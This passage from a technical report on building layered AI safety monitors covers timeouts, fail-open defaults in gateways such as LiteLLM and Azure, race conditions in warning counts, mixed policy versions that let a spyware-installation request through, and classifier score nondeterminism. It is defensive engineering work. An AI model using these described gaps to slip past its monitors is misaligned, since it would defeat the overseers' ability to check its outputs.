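Slow answers are common enough to matter. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) measured a small classifier that took a median of 41 milliseconds, but more than 326 milliseconds for the slowest 1% of calls. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) aimed to answer 90% of calls within 100 milliseconds and answered them within about 60, but such a target doesn't limit how long the slowest 10% can take.

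Here, engineers sometimes cite a theorem from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985). It concerns processes that must all agree on one of two values, such as whether to save a change to a shared database. The processes have no synchronized clocks, any message can take arbitrarily long, and one process may stop without warning. Under these conditions, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision, even if the network eventually delivers every message exactly once. The proof shows that some starting situation leaves both values possible, and that a suitable choice of delays can keep both possible forever.

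The theorem shows that some sequence of delays prevents a decision, but not that such sequences are likely, so it doesn't rule out agreement in practice. It also assumes that the processes have no clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the field needs more realistic assumptions about timing, or weaker requirements, such as a procedure that finishes with probability 1.

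The theorem also doesn't apply directly to most layered safety decisions. If one program collects the answers and decides, no agreement between processes is needed. The theorem would matter if several copies of that program, perhaps in different data centres, had to reach the same verdict while one of them might fail. For a single program, the useful part is an assumption that Fischer and colleagues make before the proof, that without limits on speed or a way to detect failures, a process can't distinguish a dead process from a slow one. A timeout limits how long the program waits but doesn't remove that uncertainty, so the program will sometimes give up on a tier that was about to reply.

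### What common tools do when a check gives no answer

Some tools fail open unless the customer changes a setting or adds a check. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if Azure OpenAI's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response carries the normal success code, with an error message in the filter results field. Microsoft tells developers to look for that message, and an application that checks only the success code will treat unfiltered text as filtered.

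LiteLLM is a gateway that connects applications to many models and monitors. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway by default waits 30 seconds for Cygnal, a monitor from the security company Gray Swan, then lets the request proceed and logs that the monitor failed to respond. It does the same if the score is missing, NaN or outside the range from 0 to 1. For another monitor, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, the default is instead to block the request after waiting 10 seconds, according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*.

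One product can have both defaults. According to documentation from Fiddler, a monitoring software company, its guardrail blocks if the gateway can't reach Fiddler's server, but allows if the server responds and one of the checks inside it times out. A developer who tests the setup by unplugging the server will see it block and may wrongly conclude that it always fails closed.

The access-control software company Axiomatics treats a missing answer as a separate value. Its *Combining algorithms* describes a "deny overrides" rule in which any "deny" wins, then any "indeterminate", and only then "permit". A safety system can also keep "no answer" as a separate value and convert it into an allow or a block in one place, at the end. The designers can then change the policy without changing each tier, and the log shows whether a tier approved the message or never judged it.

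### Fail-open or fail-closed

In the invented system, the second classifier misses its deadline in 2% of calls. If 10,000 harmful messages arrive that only this classifier would catch, failing open lets about 200 of them through. Failing closed stops them all but also blocks harmless messages. When 10% of all traffic goes to the second classifier, it misses its deadline on 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, of all traffic. On a service with a million messages a day, failing closed would therefore block 2,000 messages a day that the classifier hadn't judged.

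Which is worse depends on how many of the messages that reach the classifier are harmful, and on the cost of each mistake. Let h be the harmful share, and assume that the classifier would have judged every message correctly if it had replied. Failing closed costs less when

cost of one harmful allow ÷ cost of one wrongful block > (1 − h) ÷ h

If 1 in 200 of these messages is harmful, the right-hand side is 199. Of the 2,000 missed deadlines a day, about 10 would involve harmful messages and 1,990 harmless ones. Most people would accept annoying 199 users to stop one answer that helps with a biological weapon, but not to stop one rude joke.

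A faster classifier would reduce both kinds of mistake in proportion, but it wouldn't change which policy is better, because the 2% does not appear in the condition. The better policy can differ between tiers and between topics, because h and the severity of each kind of mistake differ.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) bases its decision on a similar comparison of harms. It checks whether a programmer's prompt to a coding agent contains confidential data, and it blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than 10 seconds, returns an error or gives an answer that the software can't read. The paper argues that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

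### Alternatives to a hard choice at the deadline

**Waiting longer** reduces the number of missing answers. In the second run of the phone question, the classifier replied 130 milliseconds after its deadline, so a slightly longer wait would have produced the right verdict. Each extension of the deadline helps less than the last, because the slowest calls can take many times the median. The user also waits out the full deadline whenever a tier crashes. To shorten the wait, the system can generate the model's response while the tiers run and hold it back until they finish, as it can with an agent's tool calls. LiteLLM's parallel mode does this, but blocking a response doesn't stop the model from generating it, so the customer still pays for the whole response.

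The system could also send each request to two servers. Both would miss the deadline in only 0.04% of cases if their delays were independent, but delays on an overloaded service are not, and the extra requests increase the load.

**A restricted answer** is acceptable whatever the missing verdict would have been. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, rejects actions when its checks fail, except for a short list such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. An assistant could answer the phone question by suggesting that the user contact the seller. The restricted path must not depend on the component that failed, and *AuthGuard-R* warns that a crash of the authorization software must never lead the robot to run the model's original command.

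**A provisional verdict** lets the answer start streaming and stops it if a block arrives later. The invented system already does this with the reviewing model, and it should do the same with the second classifier's late reply, which it currently discards. A block at 640 milliseconds would have stopped the answer after 130 milliseconds of streaming, when the user had seen about 4% of it. If the combination rule is the maximum, late blocks need no special case, because they raise the verdict just as early ones would.

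A provisional allow works only while the system can still stop the action or repair its effects. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe online shops that accept an order without checking the stock everywhere, then send an apology and a coupon if the item turns out to be gone. This approach works less well for a leaked password, because the leak can't be reversed. For actions that the system can't undo, the queue described earlier acts as a provisional block until an allow arrives.

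### False alarms add up

The main argument against letting any block win is that each added tier brings its own false alarms. If n tiers each wrongly block a share p of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, the system blocks

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on a set of selected examples. It caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless cases. Three independent monitors with these error rates would together block almost a quarter of harmless messages.

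| Rule for three such monitors | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| Two must agree to block | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| All three must agree to block | 0.07% | 38.6% |

Real monitors often make mistakes on the same messages, so these figures exaggerate the differences between the rules. If all three monitors always erred together, every rule would block 9% of harmless messages and miss 15% of dangerous ones. The test sets may also be harder than ordinary traffic. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) lists false-alarm rates of 7.2% to 12.4% for similar models on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to resemble dangerous ones.

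The answer to this argument is to set thresholds for the whole system, not for each tier alone. The combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the tiers' rates, however their mistakes overlap, so a team that can accept 3% in total could allow each of three tiers 1%. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) applied this method to a single classifier, fixing a false-alarm budget of 3% and choosing a threshold that wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless inputs and missed 2.0% of harmful ones. Stricter budgets make each tier miss more harmful messages, but a harmful message has to get past every tier.

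A cascade avoids much of the problem, since a harmless message has to trigger both tiers before the system blocks it, but a harmful message gets through if either tier misses it.

Requiring two of three monitors to agree also gives the same verdict in any arrival order, and a slow tier delays it less often. Once two answers match, the third can't change the verdict. With the error rates above, the first two answers would agree on about 84% of harmless messages, and the system could allow those that both monitors had passed without waiting for the third. If one monitor's block is enough to stop a message, the system has to wait for all three answers before it can allow anything.

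## Keeping every tier on the same policy and the same user history

Even an order-insensitive rule gives a different verdict if a tier changes its answer, which can happen when stored state changes. This state includes the policy version, thresholds, blocklists, verdicts saved from earlier requests, and flags or warning counts on the user's account. Several servers usually hold copies of this state, and a change doesn't reach them all at once.

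### Flags that arrive after the next message

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from separate conversations. For flagged users, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests (those that could help an attacker or a defender) that it would normally answer.

ChatGPT uses a similar record. A separate model writes short notes about earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, so far suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

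OpenAI gives no figure for how soon a flag or a note takes effect. A model has to read the first conversation and write its conclusion to storage, and that record then has to reach the server that handles the next conversation. If the user starts a second conversation before the record arrives, the system will presumably treat them as an ordinary user, and it may refuse the same request a minute later. This is an inference from the design, and OpenAI has reported no such case.

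When a program calls Astra without a persistent conversation identifier, OpenAI's misalignment monitor can't connect the requests into one sequence or pause the conversation. OpenAI is testing a system for customers whose prompts it may not keep, which sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

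An agent's recorded history can lag behind its actions within a single task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a ledger of the most sensitive data a task has accessed, updated when a step completes. If an agent reads a salary file and contacts an outside website in parallel, the check on the website call may run before the ledger includes the salary file. Updating the ledger when the read starts would prevent this.

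### Two warnings that count as one

Suppose the invented system adds a warning to an account for each request it blocks and suspends the account at four warnings. A user with two warnings sends two forbidden requests at almost the same time, and different servers handle them.

| Time | First server | Second server | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads 2 | | 2 |
| 5 ms | | Reads 2 | 2 |
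| 10 ms | Writes 3 | | 3 |
| 15 ms | | Writes 3 | 3 |

The user has earned four warnings, but the count is three, so the account stays open. The count won't reach the limit unless the user earns another warning. Programmers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026), which concerns agents that share stored text, defines it as two agents reading the same version of a record and both saving changes based on that version, with the second agent not rereading the record after the first save.

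Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with a spending limit shared by several agents. A Python program that didn't control simultaneous access to the budget exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. Three programs that did control access, one of them with an ordinary lock, never exceeded the limit. With a single agent, a simple counter worked in all 30 runs, so a developer who tests one request at a time won't find the fault.

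An atomic counter fixes it. The database adds one to the stored number and returns the result in one indivisible step, so one server gets 3, and the other gets 4 and suspends the account. A conditional write also works. Each server writes 3 only if the stored value is still 2. The second server's write fails, so that server reads the new value and tries again with 4.

An atomic counter can still count too high. If the database's reply gets lost and the server repeats its request, one offence adds two warnings. The system can avoid this by storing a set of offence identifiers and counting them, because adding an identifier a second time doesn't change the set.

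A system that limits answers, such as to five borderline chemistry answers a day, has to raise the count before it starts each answer. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a preliminary check, which rejects work that would exceed the limit but sets no quota aside, from a reservation, which records the maximum possible use in advance and corrects it later. Two requests can both pass a preliminary check for the fifth answer, but only one can reserve that answer.

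### Two policies in one decision

Tiers can also apply different versions of the policy. Suppose policy 7 puts a spyware app's name on the fast screen's blocklist, so every message that mentions the app is blocked, including questions from journalists. Policy 8 removes the name and adds a spyware category to the second classifier. While policy 8 is rolling out to the servers, a user asks how to secretly install the app on a partner's phone.

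| Fast screen uses | Second classifier uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 7 | Policy 7 | Fast screen blocks |
| Policy 7 | Policy 8 | Fast screen blocks |
| Policy 8 | Policy 8 | Second classifier blocks |
| Policy 8 | Policy 7 | System allows |

Either policy blocks this message when both tiers use it, but a mixture of the two policies allows it. If the fast screen gets policy 8 thirty seconds before the second classifier, about 350 of the service's million daily messages will arrive in between, and any that ask for this kind of help will get through.

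This can happen because the new policy loosens one tier and tightens another. If a change only tightens tiers, and a block from any tier blocks the request, a mixed verdict can't be more lenient than the old policy. So the team could publish policy 8 in two parts, first adding the spyware category to every copy of the second classifier, then taking the name off the blocklist once all the copies had confirmed the change. To undo the change, they would have to put the name back on the blocklist before removing the category.

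### How fresh each copy has to be

Linearizability is one of several consistency guarantees for a store with multiple copies. It means that every read and write appears to happen at a single instant between its start and its end, as if there were only one copy. Once a server has finished writing a flag, every read that starts later returns that flag or a newer value, wherever the reader is. Linearizability alone would not have prevented the lost warning, because both servers correctly read 2 before either wrote 3. To prevent that loss, the store must also perform the read and the write as one step.

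A snapshot read returns all values as they stood at one moment, which may be slightly in the past. In the spyware example, if both tiers read from the same snapshot, they would both get policy 7 or both get policy 8.

Eventual consistency guarantees only that all copies will match at some point after the changes stop. Until then, one server may have a flag that another doesn't, and there is no limit on how long this can last.

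*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Google's access-control system, describes a problem in which Alice removes Bob's access to a document and Charlie then adds new text to it. A server with an old copy of the permissions could show Bob the new text. Always reading the latest permissions would prevent this, but that stronger guarantee would require slow communication between distant data centres and make the service less available.

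Zanzibar instead issues a timestamped token when somebody changes the document. The application stores the token with the new text, and every later check has to use permissions at least as recent as the token. About 99% of checks had tokens more than ten seconds old, so a nearby server could usually answer them. In one week in 2018, 95% of the checks with these older tokens finished within about 9 milliseconds, compared with 60 milliseconds for checks with newer tokens. The median for both was about 3 milliseconds. Pang and colleagues also allow for a delay of up to ten seconds when the database has to choose a new main copy.

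A safety system could issue a similar token when it flags an account and attach the token to the user's session. Only users with a recent flag would then wait for fresh data. A login from another device wouldn't have the token, so it would need a fresh read.

| Stored state | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, thresholds and blocklists | The same snapshot for every tier | Little delay, but servers must keep several versions |
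| Warning count with a limit | An atomic update | A trip to the main copy for each warning, and no updates while it is unreachable |
| New flag on an account | A read at least as recent as the flag | A slower read for recently flagged users |
| Ban that must apply everywhere at once | A linearizable read | A slower read for every request, and a fail-open or fail-closed choice when the store is down |
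| Statistics for later review | Eventual consistency | No delay, but recent figures may be incomplete |

If warnings never expire, a server that sees four can suspend the account without checking the other copies, for the same reason that a system can block early. If it sees only three, it can't conclude that the account is below the limit, because another copy may hold a fourth.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

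AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how a race between two copies of the same program disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud on the night of 19 October 2025.

DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Amazon automated the updates to DynamoDB's DNS records because its pool of servers changes constantly. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan for where traffic should go, and three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

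1. One Enactor checked its plan and began applying it, but unusual delays forced it to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main DynamoDB record for Northern Virginia and wrote its old plan over the newer one.
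4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the record lost all its addresses.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40.

Other services took much longer to recover. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them. When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this. New virtual machines did not launch normally again until 1:50 p.m., and the event lasted more than 14 hours.

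Each DNS update was already a transaction, so no record could end up with parts of two plans. But the first Enactor checked the plan's version before the transaction, and the result was out of date by the time it wrote the plan (a check-to-use gap). A write with the condition "only if the current plan is older than this one" would have failed harmlessly. The clean-up also should have deleted a plan only if no record was using it. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the race, but its account doesn't describe the fix.

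A slow configuration server could similarly write policy 7 over policy 8, and every tier would then apply the wrong rules. Putting the version condition in the write prevents this, but it also stops engineers from restoring policy 7 if policy 8 is faulty. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends publishing the old rules under a new number, here policy 9, and then revoking any permissions issued under the faulty version. Lowering the minimum accepted version instead would make revoked permissions valid again.

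The outage also shows that an account-data store may return wrong data when it fails. Amazon's support site could bypass its account-data service if the service didn't respond, but during the outage the service responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

### One version number for each decision

To avoid mixing policies, the system can choose a policy version when a message arrives and send the version number to every tier. Zanzibar does this for its configuration. A monitoring job tracks which versions each server has, and the server that receives a request picks a version that all the servers can use. In a safety system, a tier that doesn't have the chosen version should return no answer, and the system should then apply its rule for missing answers.

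The version number has to identify everything that can change a tier's answer, including its model and instructions. *Persona Guardrail* copies its lists of allowed and blocked intents into a deployment snapshot that later edits don't affect, so a version can't change after approval. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) also treats the time of evaluation as an input. If a new rule takes effect at midnight, the fast screen may finish before then and the reviewing model after, so the system should also fix the evaluation time at the start.

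Locking in a policy version too early can delay an urgent restriction. An agent may work for hours, so the system should choose a version for each action, not for the whole task. Just before an irreversible action, it can also confirm that the version is still current. The software in *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) verifies the policy version, among other details, before an action runs. If the policy has changed, the system can decide again under the new one.

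Even when every tier uses the same policy version, that version may be out of date. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent at a financial institution that kept demanding extra identity checks from customers who no longer needed them. The new policy had arrived, but no one had approved it yet. Internal auditors found the problem, which the agent's monitoring had missed. The institution kept the approval step, but now sends affected cases to human reviewers until the new policy is approved.

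Saved verdicts can also remain in use after the policy that produced them has changed. Deleting them all when the policy changes can miss some, because a slow tier may finish a check under policy 7 and save its verdict just after the deletion. It is safer to include the policy version in the key under which the system stores each verdict, as Zanzibar does with snapshot timestamps, so that a lookup under policy 8 can't find a verdict from policy 7. The key should also include the user's risk level, or a flagged user could receive an "allow" saved for somebody else.

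After a policy change, the system has no saved verdicts under the new version, so the classifiers suddenly have more work and may miss more deadlines. Zanzibar limits such surges by processing only one of several identical requests while the others wait for its result.

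## Getting the same score for the same text from a classifier

A classifier can give the same message slightly different scores on different days, even if every tier answers in time and uses the same policy version and user history. This is because the score also depends on the serving context, meaning the batch, padding, number format, hardware and software. The combination rule can't correct these differences because it takes the scores as given.

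### How a busy server changes the arithmetic

As the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 showed, rounding makes addition depend on order. The effect is larger on an imaginary computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

The exact answer is 1,008. In the first line, each 4 is lost because the computer rounds 1,004 back to 1,000. In the second line, the two 4s together make 8, which is large enough to change the last digit the computer keeps.

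A classifier's score is the product of a huge number of sums, many of them with thousands of terms. The order of addition in those sums can change with the load on the server:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) handles many texts together much faster than one after another. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service.
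2. The software chooses a routine, called a kernel, to suit the shape of the batch. With only one text, many of the processor's cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add up their partial results. With many texts, each core can do whole sums by itself.
3. The same four numbers are therefore added as (a + b) + (c + d) in a small batch and as ((a + b) + c) + d in a large one, in an example from Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*.
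4. The two results may round differently, and the difference passes through the later layers of the model to the score.

A model is batch-invariant if its result for one input doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Most of the standard kernels Zhao and colleagues list lack this property.

A server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but a user can't control who else is using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the main problem is not a race between GPU threads, which engineers used to blame. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each thread added its result to a shared total as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which threads finished first. The kernels that a language model normally uses to process text don't add numbers that way, and multiplying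 the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

Testing a classifier by sending it the same message ten times on an idle server can mislead an engineer. Each run has a batch size of one, so all ten scores match, but the test doesn't show whether they would match on a busy server.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always takes the most probable token. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were the same.

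The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software took.

### What happens to classifiers

A classifier usually reads the text once and returns its scores, whereas a model that writes text feeds each token back into itself, so small differences can grow. Until recently, hardly anyone had measured how much a classifier's scores vary for the same text. To measure this, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 classifiers, combining four designs (two based on the language model BERT and two on GPT-2) with three sizes, five public datasets and three random starting points. They then changed one part of the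 serving context at a time.

They dropped 22 classifiers that did little better than guessing, because a classifier that gives every text the same label looks perfectly stable. They also checked that repeating a run in an identical context gave identical scores, so any difference had to come from the setting they had changed.

At full 32-bit precision, changing the batch size changed no labels across 226,104 comparisons and moved no probability by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. But large models usually run in 16-bit formats to save time and memory. One of these, bf16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In bf16, changing the batch size alone moved one prediction's probabilities by 56.7 percentage points.

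That shift did not change the label. With two classes it would have, because a probability that moves by more than 50 points has to cross 0.5. With more classes, the leading class can fall from 0.95 to 0.38 and still have the highest probability. A record of labels would show no change, but a monitor that blocks at 0.70 would have blocked the text in only one of the two runs.

Padding changed about 10% of labels on average, more than anything else that varied between requests. The texts in a batch must all have the same length, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones, often up to the length of the longest. All the changes came from the GPT-2 designs, where about one label in five changed. The BERT designs had no changes in 176,778 comparisons.

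Padding can change a message's score because of how GPT-2 numbers its tokens. These classifiers padded shorter messages on the left and took each token's position from its column. A 20-token message therefore occupies positions 30 to 49 when batched with a 50-token message, and positions 180 to 199 when batched with a 200-token one. GPT-2 adds a different learned set of numbers to a token at each position, so the model receives different input in the two cases. More precise arithmetic doesn't fix this. Even among two-class predictions to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 98%, padding changed 51 of 46,006.

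BERT puts the filler on the right, so the message always starts at position 0. Newer models mostly use rotary positions, which depend only on the distance between tokens. Kasa and colleagues found no label changes in 29,463 comparisons with Qwen3, which uses rotary positions and has its filler on the left. A safety classifier built on a recent model is therefore likely to avoid this problem, unless its code has a similar bug. In one test, code that read the score from a fixed column instead of the message's last real token changed 3 of 64 labels.

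**Other users' texts** affected the result in only one arrangement. To save computation, some servers convert a model's internal numbers to 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. With a dynamic scale, the largest number in the whole batch determines the size of each step. If that number is 12.7, each step is 0.1, and the software stores 0.34 as 3 steps, or 0.3. If another user's text raises the largest number to 25.4, each step becomes 0.2, and the software stores the same 0.34 as 2 steps, or 0.4.

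In a batch of 256, changing only the other texts in this way changed 14 of 384 labels (about 3.7%). These changes came from the GPT-2 design, which compares how probable the whole text is under each label, so small errors from every token add up. The standard BERT classifier hardly changed. In the 16-bit and 32-bit formats, the content of the other texts made no difference as long as the batch kept the same shape.

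Most monitors act on a threshold rather than on the most probable label. Switching from 32-bit numbers to bf16 changed 3.1% of threshold decisions, and changing the padding changed 18.5%. The most probable label changed less often in both cases. A team that tunes its thresholds on a test server should therefore tune them again if the live service uses a different number format or different hardware.

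These percentages may not apply to a deployed safety monitor. The classifiers were small, with at most 12 layers, and Kasa and colleagues trained most of them from scratch. The datasets covered topics such as film reviews, news and emotions. The team tested one GPU model, one CPU and two phones, but not the software that large services use to run models. The causes should carry over better than the rates, because they follow from how the arithmetic and the position numbering work. Larger models may vary more. Among predictions whose label stayed the same, the average shift from a change in batch size was about 100 times greater in the largest classifiers than in the smallest, though the classifiers also differed in accuracy and other ways.

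### How far from the threshold is far enough

If a team knows how much the scores can shift, it can work out which decisions are safe. Let p be a classifier's probabilities in one run and q its probabilities in another. The total variation between them is

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so whatever some classes lose, others gain, and TV is the total amount that moved. No single class can gain or lose more than this. The leading class can therefore fall by at most TV while the runner-up rises by at most TV. If the margin m is the leader's advantage over the runner-up, then

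new margin ≥ m − 2 × TV

and the label can't change if m is greater than 2 × TV.

For example, if a tier assigns 0.60 to block, 0.30 to allow and 0.10 to escalate, its margin is 0.30. If at most 0.12 of the probability moves, block could fall to 0.48 and allow could rise to 0.42, so block still has the highest score. If 0.20 moves, block could fall to 0.40 and allow could rise to 0.50.

A monitor with a single score s and a threshold t has a simpler condition. If the score can shift by at most δ, the decision is safe when

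|s − t| > δ

The second classifier in the invented system has two thresholds, 0.50 and 0.70. If its scores can shift by up to 0.03, the system will always block the phone question, which scores 0.80. But a message that scores 0.72 may be blocked in one run and sent to the reviewing model in the next.

The condition for labels, that the margin is more than twice the shift, can hold even when the decision changes. A score of 0.72 for harmful leaves 0.28 for harmless, a margin of 0.44. If the score shifts by 0.04 to 0.68, the margin is far more than twice the shift and "harmful" is still the more probable label, but the decision changes if the threshold lies between 0.68 and 0.72. The conditions for labels and for decisions agree only when there are two classes and the threshold is 0.50.

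In a cascade, a message's scores have to be far enough from every threshold they are compared with. With the formula from Constitutional Classifiers++, the final score can shift by up to 0.55 times the probe's shift plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If those shifts are at most 0.02 and 0.10, the final score can move by up to 0.056. The verdict is sure to stay the same only if the final score is more than 0.056 from its threshold and the probe's score is more than 0.02 from the threshold for calling the classifier.

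A score inside the danger zone may still give the same decision every time. In one set of bf16 tests, Kasa and colleagues found that all 375 changed labels had a margin of no more than 2 × TV, as the mathematics requires, but only 56.5% of the predictions that met this condition changed. A team can't know the shift without running the model twice, so it has to estimate δ from tests, and later shifts could be larger than any seen in testing.

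Rounding the scores doesn't solve the problem. With two decimal places, 0.6950001 becomes 0.70 and 0.6949999 becomes 0.69, so messages that score near 0.695 are now the ones at risk.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Kasa and colleagues tested a remedy for each cause, and none of them fixes the others.

| Cause | Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch size changes the order of addition | Batch-invariant kernels | Identical scores for all 64 test texts | Almost none for a single text; 1.3 to 1.5 times the latency in large batches |
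| Padding changes the token positions | Numbering the real tokens from 0 | No label changes in 25,986 comparisons | Retraining, but then 2 to 2.5 times the throughput |
| Other texts change the 8-bit scale | A fixed scale, chosen in advance | Other texts had no effect | Choosing the scale on sample data before launch |
| The score is close to the decision point | Running close cases again in one fixed context | Caught all 44 changed labels | A second run for 22% of texts |

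Numbering the tokens from 0 makes the classifier faster because the software no longer has to pad every batch to the same maximum length. But the model must be trained with the same numbering that will be used when it runs. When the team changed the numbering only after training, one group of models lost up to 9.9 percentage points of accuracy. In another group, five of fifteen models began giving every text the same label, which made their output consistent but useless for classification.

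Switching to batch-invariant kernels also causes a one-time change in the scores. In bf16, the switch changed 2 of 64 labels for one of the GPT-2 designs, so a team should set its thresholds again afterwards.

Rerunning only the close cases looks like the most efficient option for a busy monitor, but the result in the table is for labels, not for decisions made at a threshold. The test used one GPT-2 classifier of film reviews. The system first ran the classifier quickly in bf16 with batches of 32, then reran the texts with the smallest margins one at a time at full precision. For a threshold of 0.80, it reran 4% of texts and caught only 18 of the 21 changed decisions. A wider zone around the threshold would presumably have caught more but required more reruns. Even the label result, 44 out of 44 changes caught, comes from a small sample and is compatible with missing up to about 7% of changes.

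The second run must always use the same context. If the server puts the message into another ordinary batch, the second score will be no more repeatable than the first. The tier's deadline also needs to include time for the second run. Otherwise the verdict would again depend on which result arrived in time.

Probes are harder to stabilise than separate classifiers. A probe reads the guarded model's activations, so its score varies with that model's serving context even if the probe's own computation is repeatable. To make probe scores fully repeatable, the company would have to run its main model with batch-invariant kernels for every user. Recomputing a score close to the threshold would require rerunning the whole exchange through the main model. These conclusions follow from the design of probes, and none of these studies tested them.

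### Deterministic modes in serving software

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, both have a setting that makes results independent of the batch. Both are off unless the operator turns them on.

According to *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta. It works on most recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs and some from AMD and Intel, and the developers have tested it on many models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. When a model is spread across several GPUs, the guarantee does not yet cover some unusual model dimensions, though none of the tested models has them.

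SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists testing, training and production use among the reasons for its deterministic mode. A reviewing model often starts every request with the same long policy, which SGLang can normally process once and cache. In deterministic mode, this caching works with several attention kernels but not with FlashInfer, which SGLang may choose automatically on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. An operator who doesn't check which kernel is in use could end up reprocessing the whole policy for every message.

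Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% when SGLang introduced its deterministic mode, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. More recently, Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown in vLLM. With batch-invariant mode on, one step of text generation for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds, up from 19.4, and throughput on large models fell by as much as 74%. Kasa and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown, of 1.3 to 1.5 times, probably because they used small classifiers and compared against less optimised software.

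A classifier that only reads text should lose less speed in batch-invariant mode than a model that writes. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests with 300 requests, the standard software finished reading all the prompts after 20 seconds and the batch-invariant mode after about 40. The standard software finished all the answers after 37 seconds and the batch-invariant mode after 124.

In a layered system, the cost also depends on which tier uses the mode. A 74% drop in throughput means the same traffic needs about 3.8 times as much hardware. If the reviewing model accounts for a tenth of the monitoring budget, the extra hardware adds 28% to the total. For a classifier that reads everything, as in the early versions of Constitutional Classifiers++, the mode could cost more than the rest of the system combined.

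Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids most of this slowdown by keeping the batch shape constant. It reads each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits large jobs that keep the server full. With a single active request, padding to more than 64 places made it slower than the batch-invariant mode, and a short message may have to wait while the server reads a long one. Both are drawbacks for a monitor that has 500 milliseconds to answer and little traffic at night.

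CoRun also assumes that a message gets the same result in any position within a batch of fixed shape. Zhao and colleagues checked this for their kernels, and 32 test prompts on each of three models gave identical results alone and in a batch of 32. But Kasa and colleagues found that moving a text to another row of the batch changed its raw scores by about 0.00001 on their GPU. That changed no labels, but it means the assumption doesn't hold for every combination of hardware and software.

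Batch-invariant modes need the same kind of testing. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the engineer monishver11, describes an automated vLLM test that should always have passed with batch invariance on, but failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs while passing on other hardware. A useful test sends the same messages alone, in small batches and in large mixed batches, and compares the raw scores down to the last digit.

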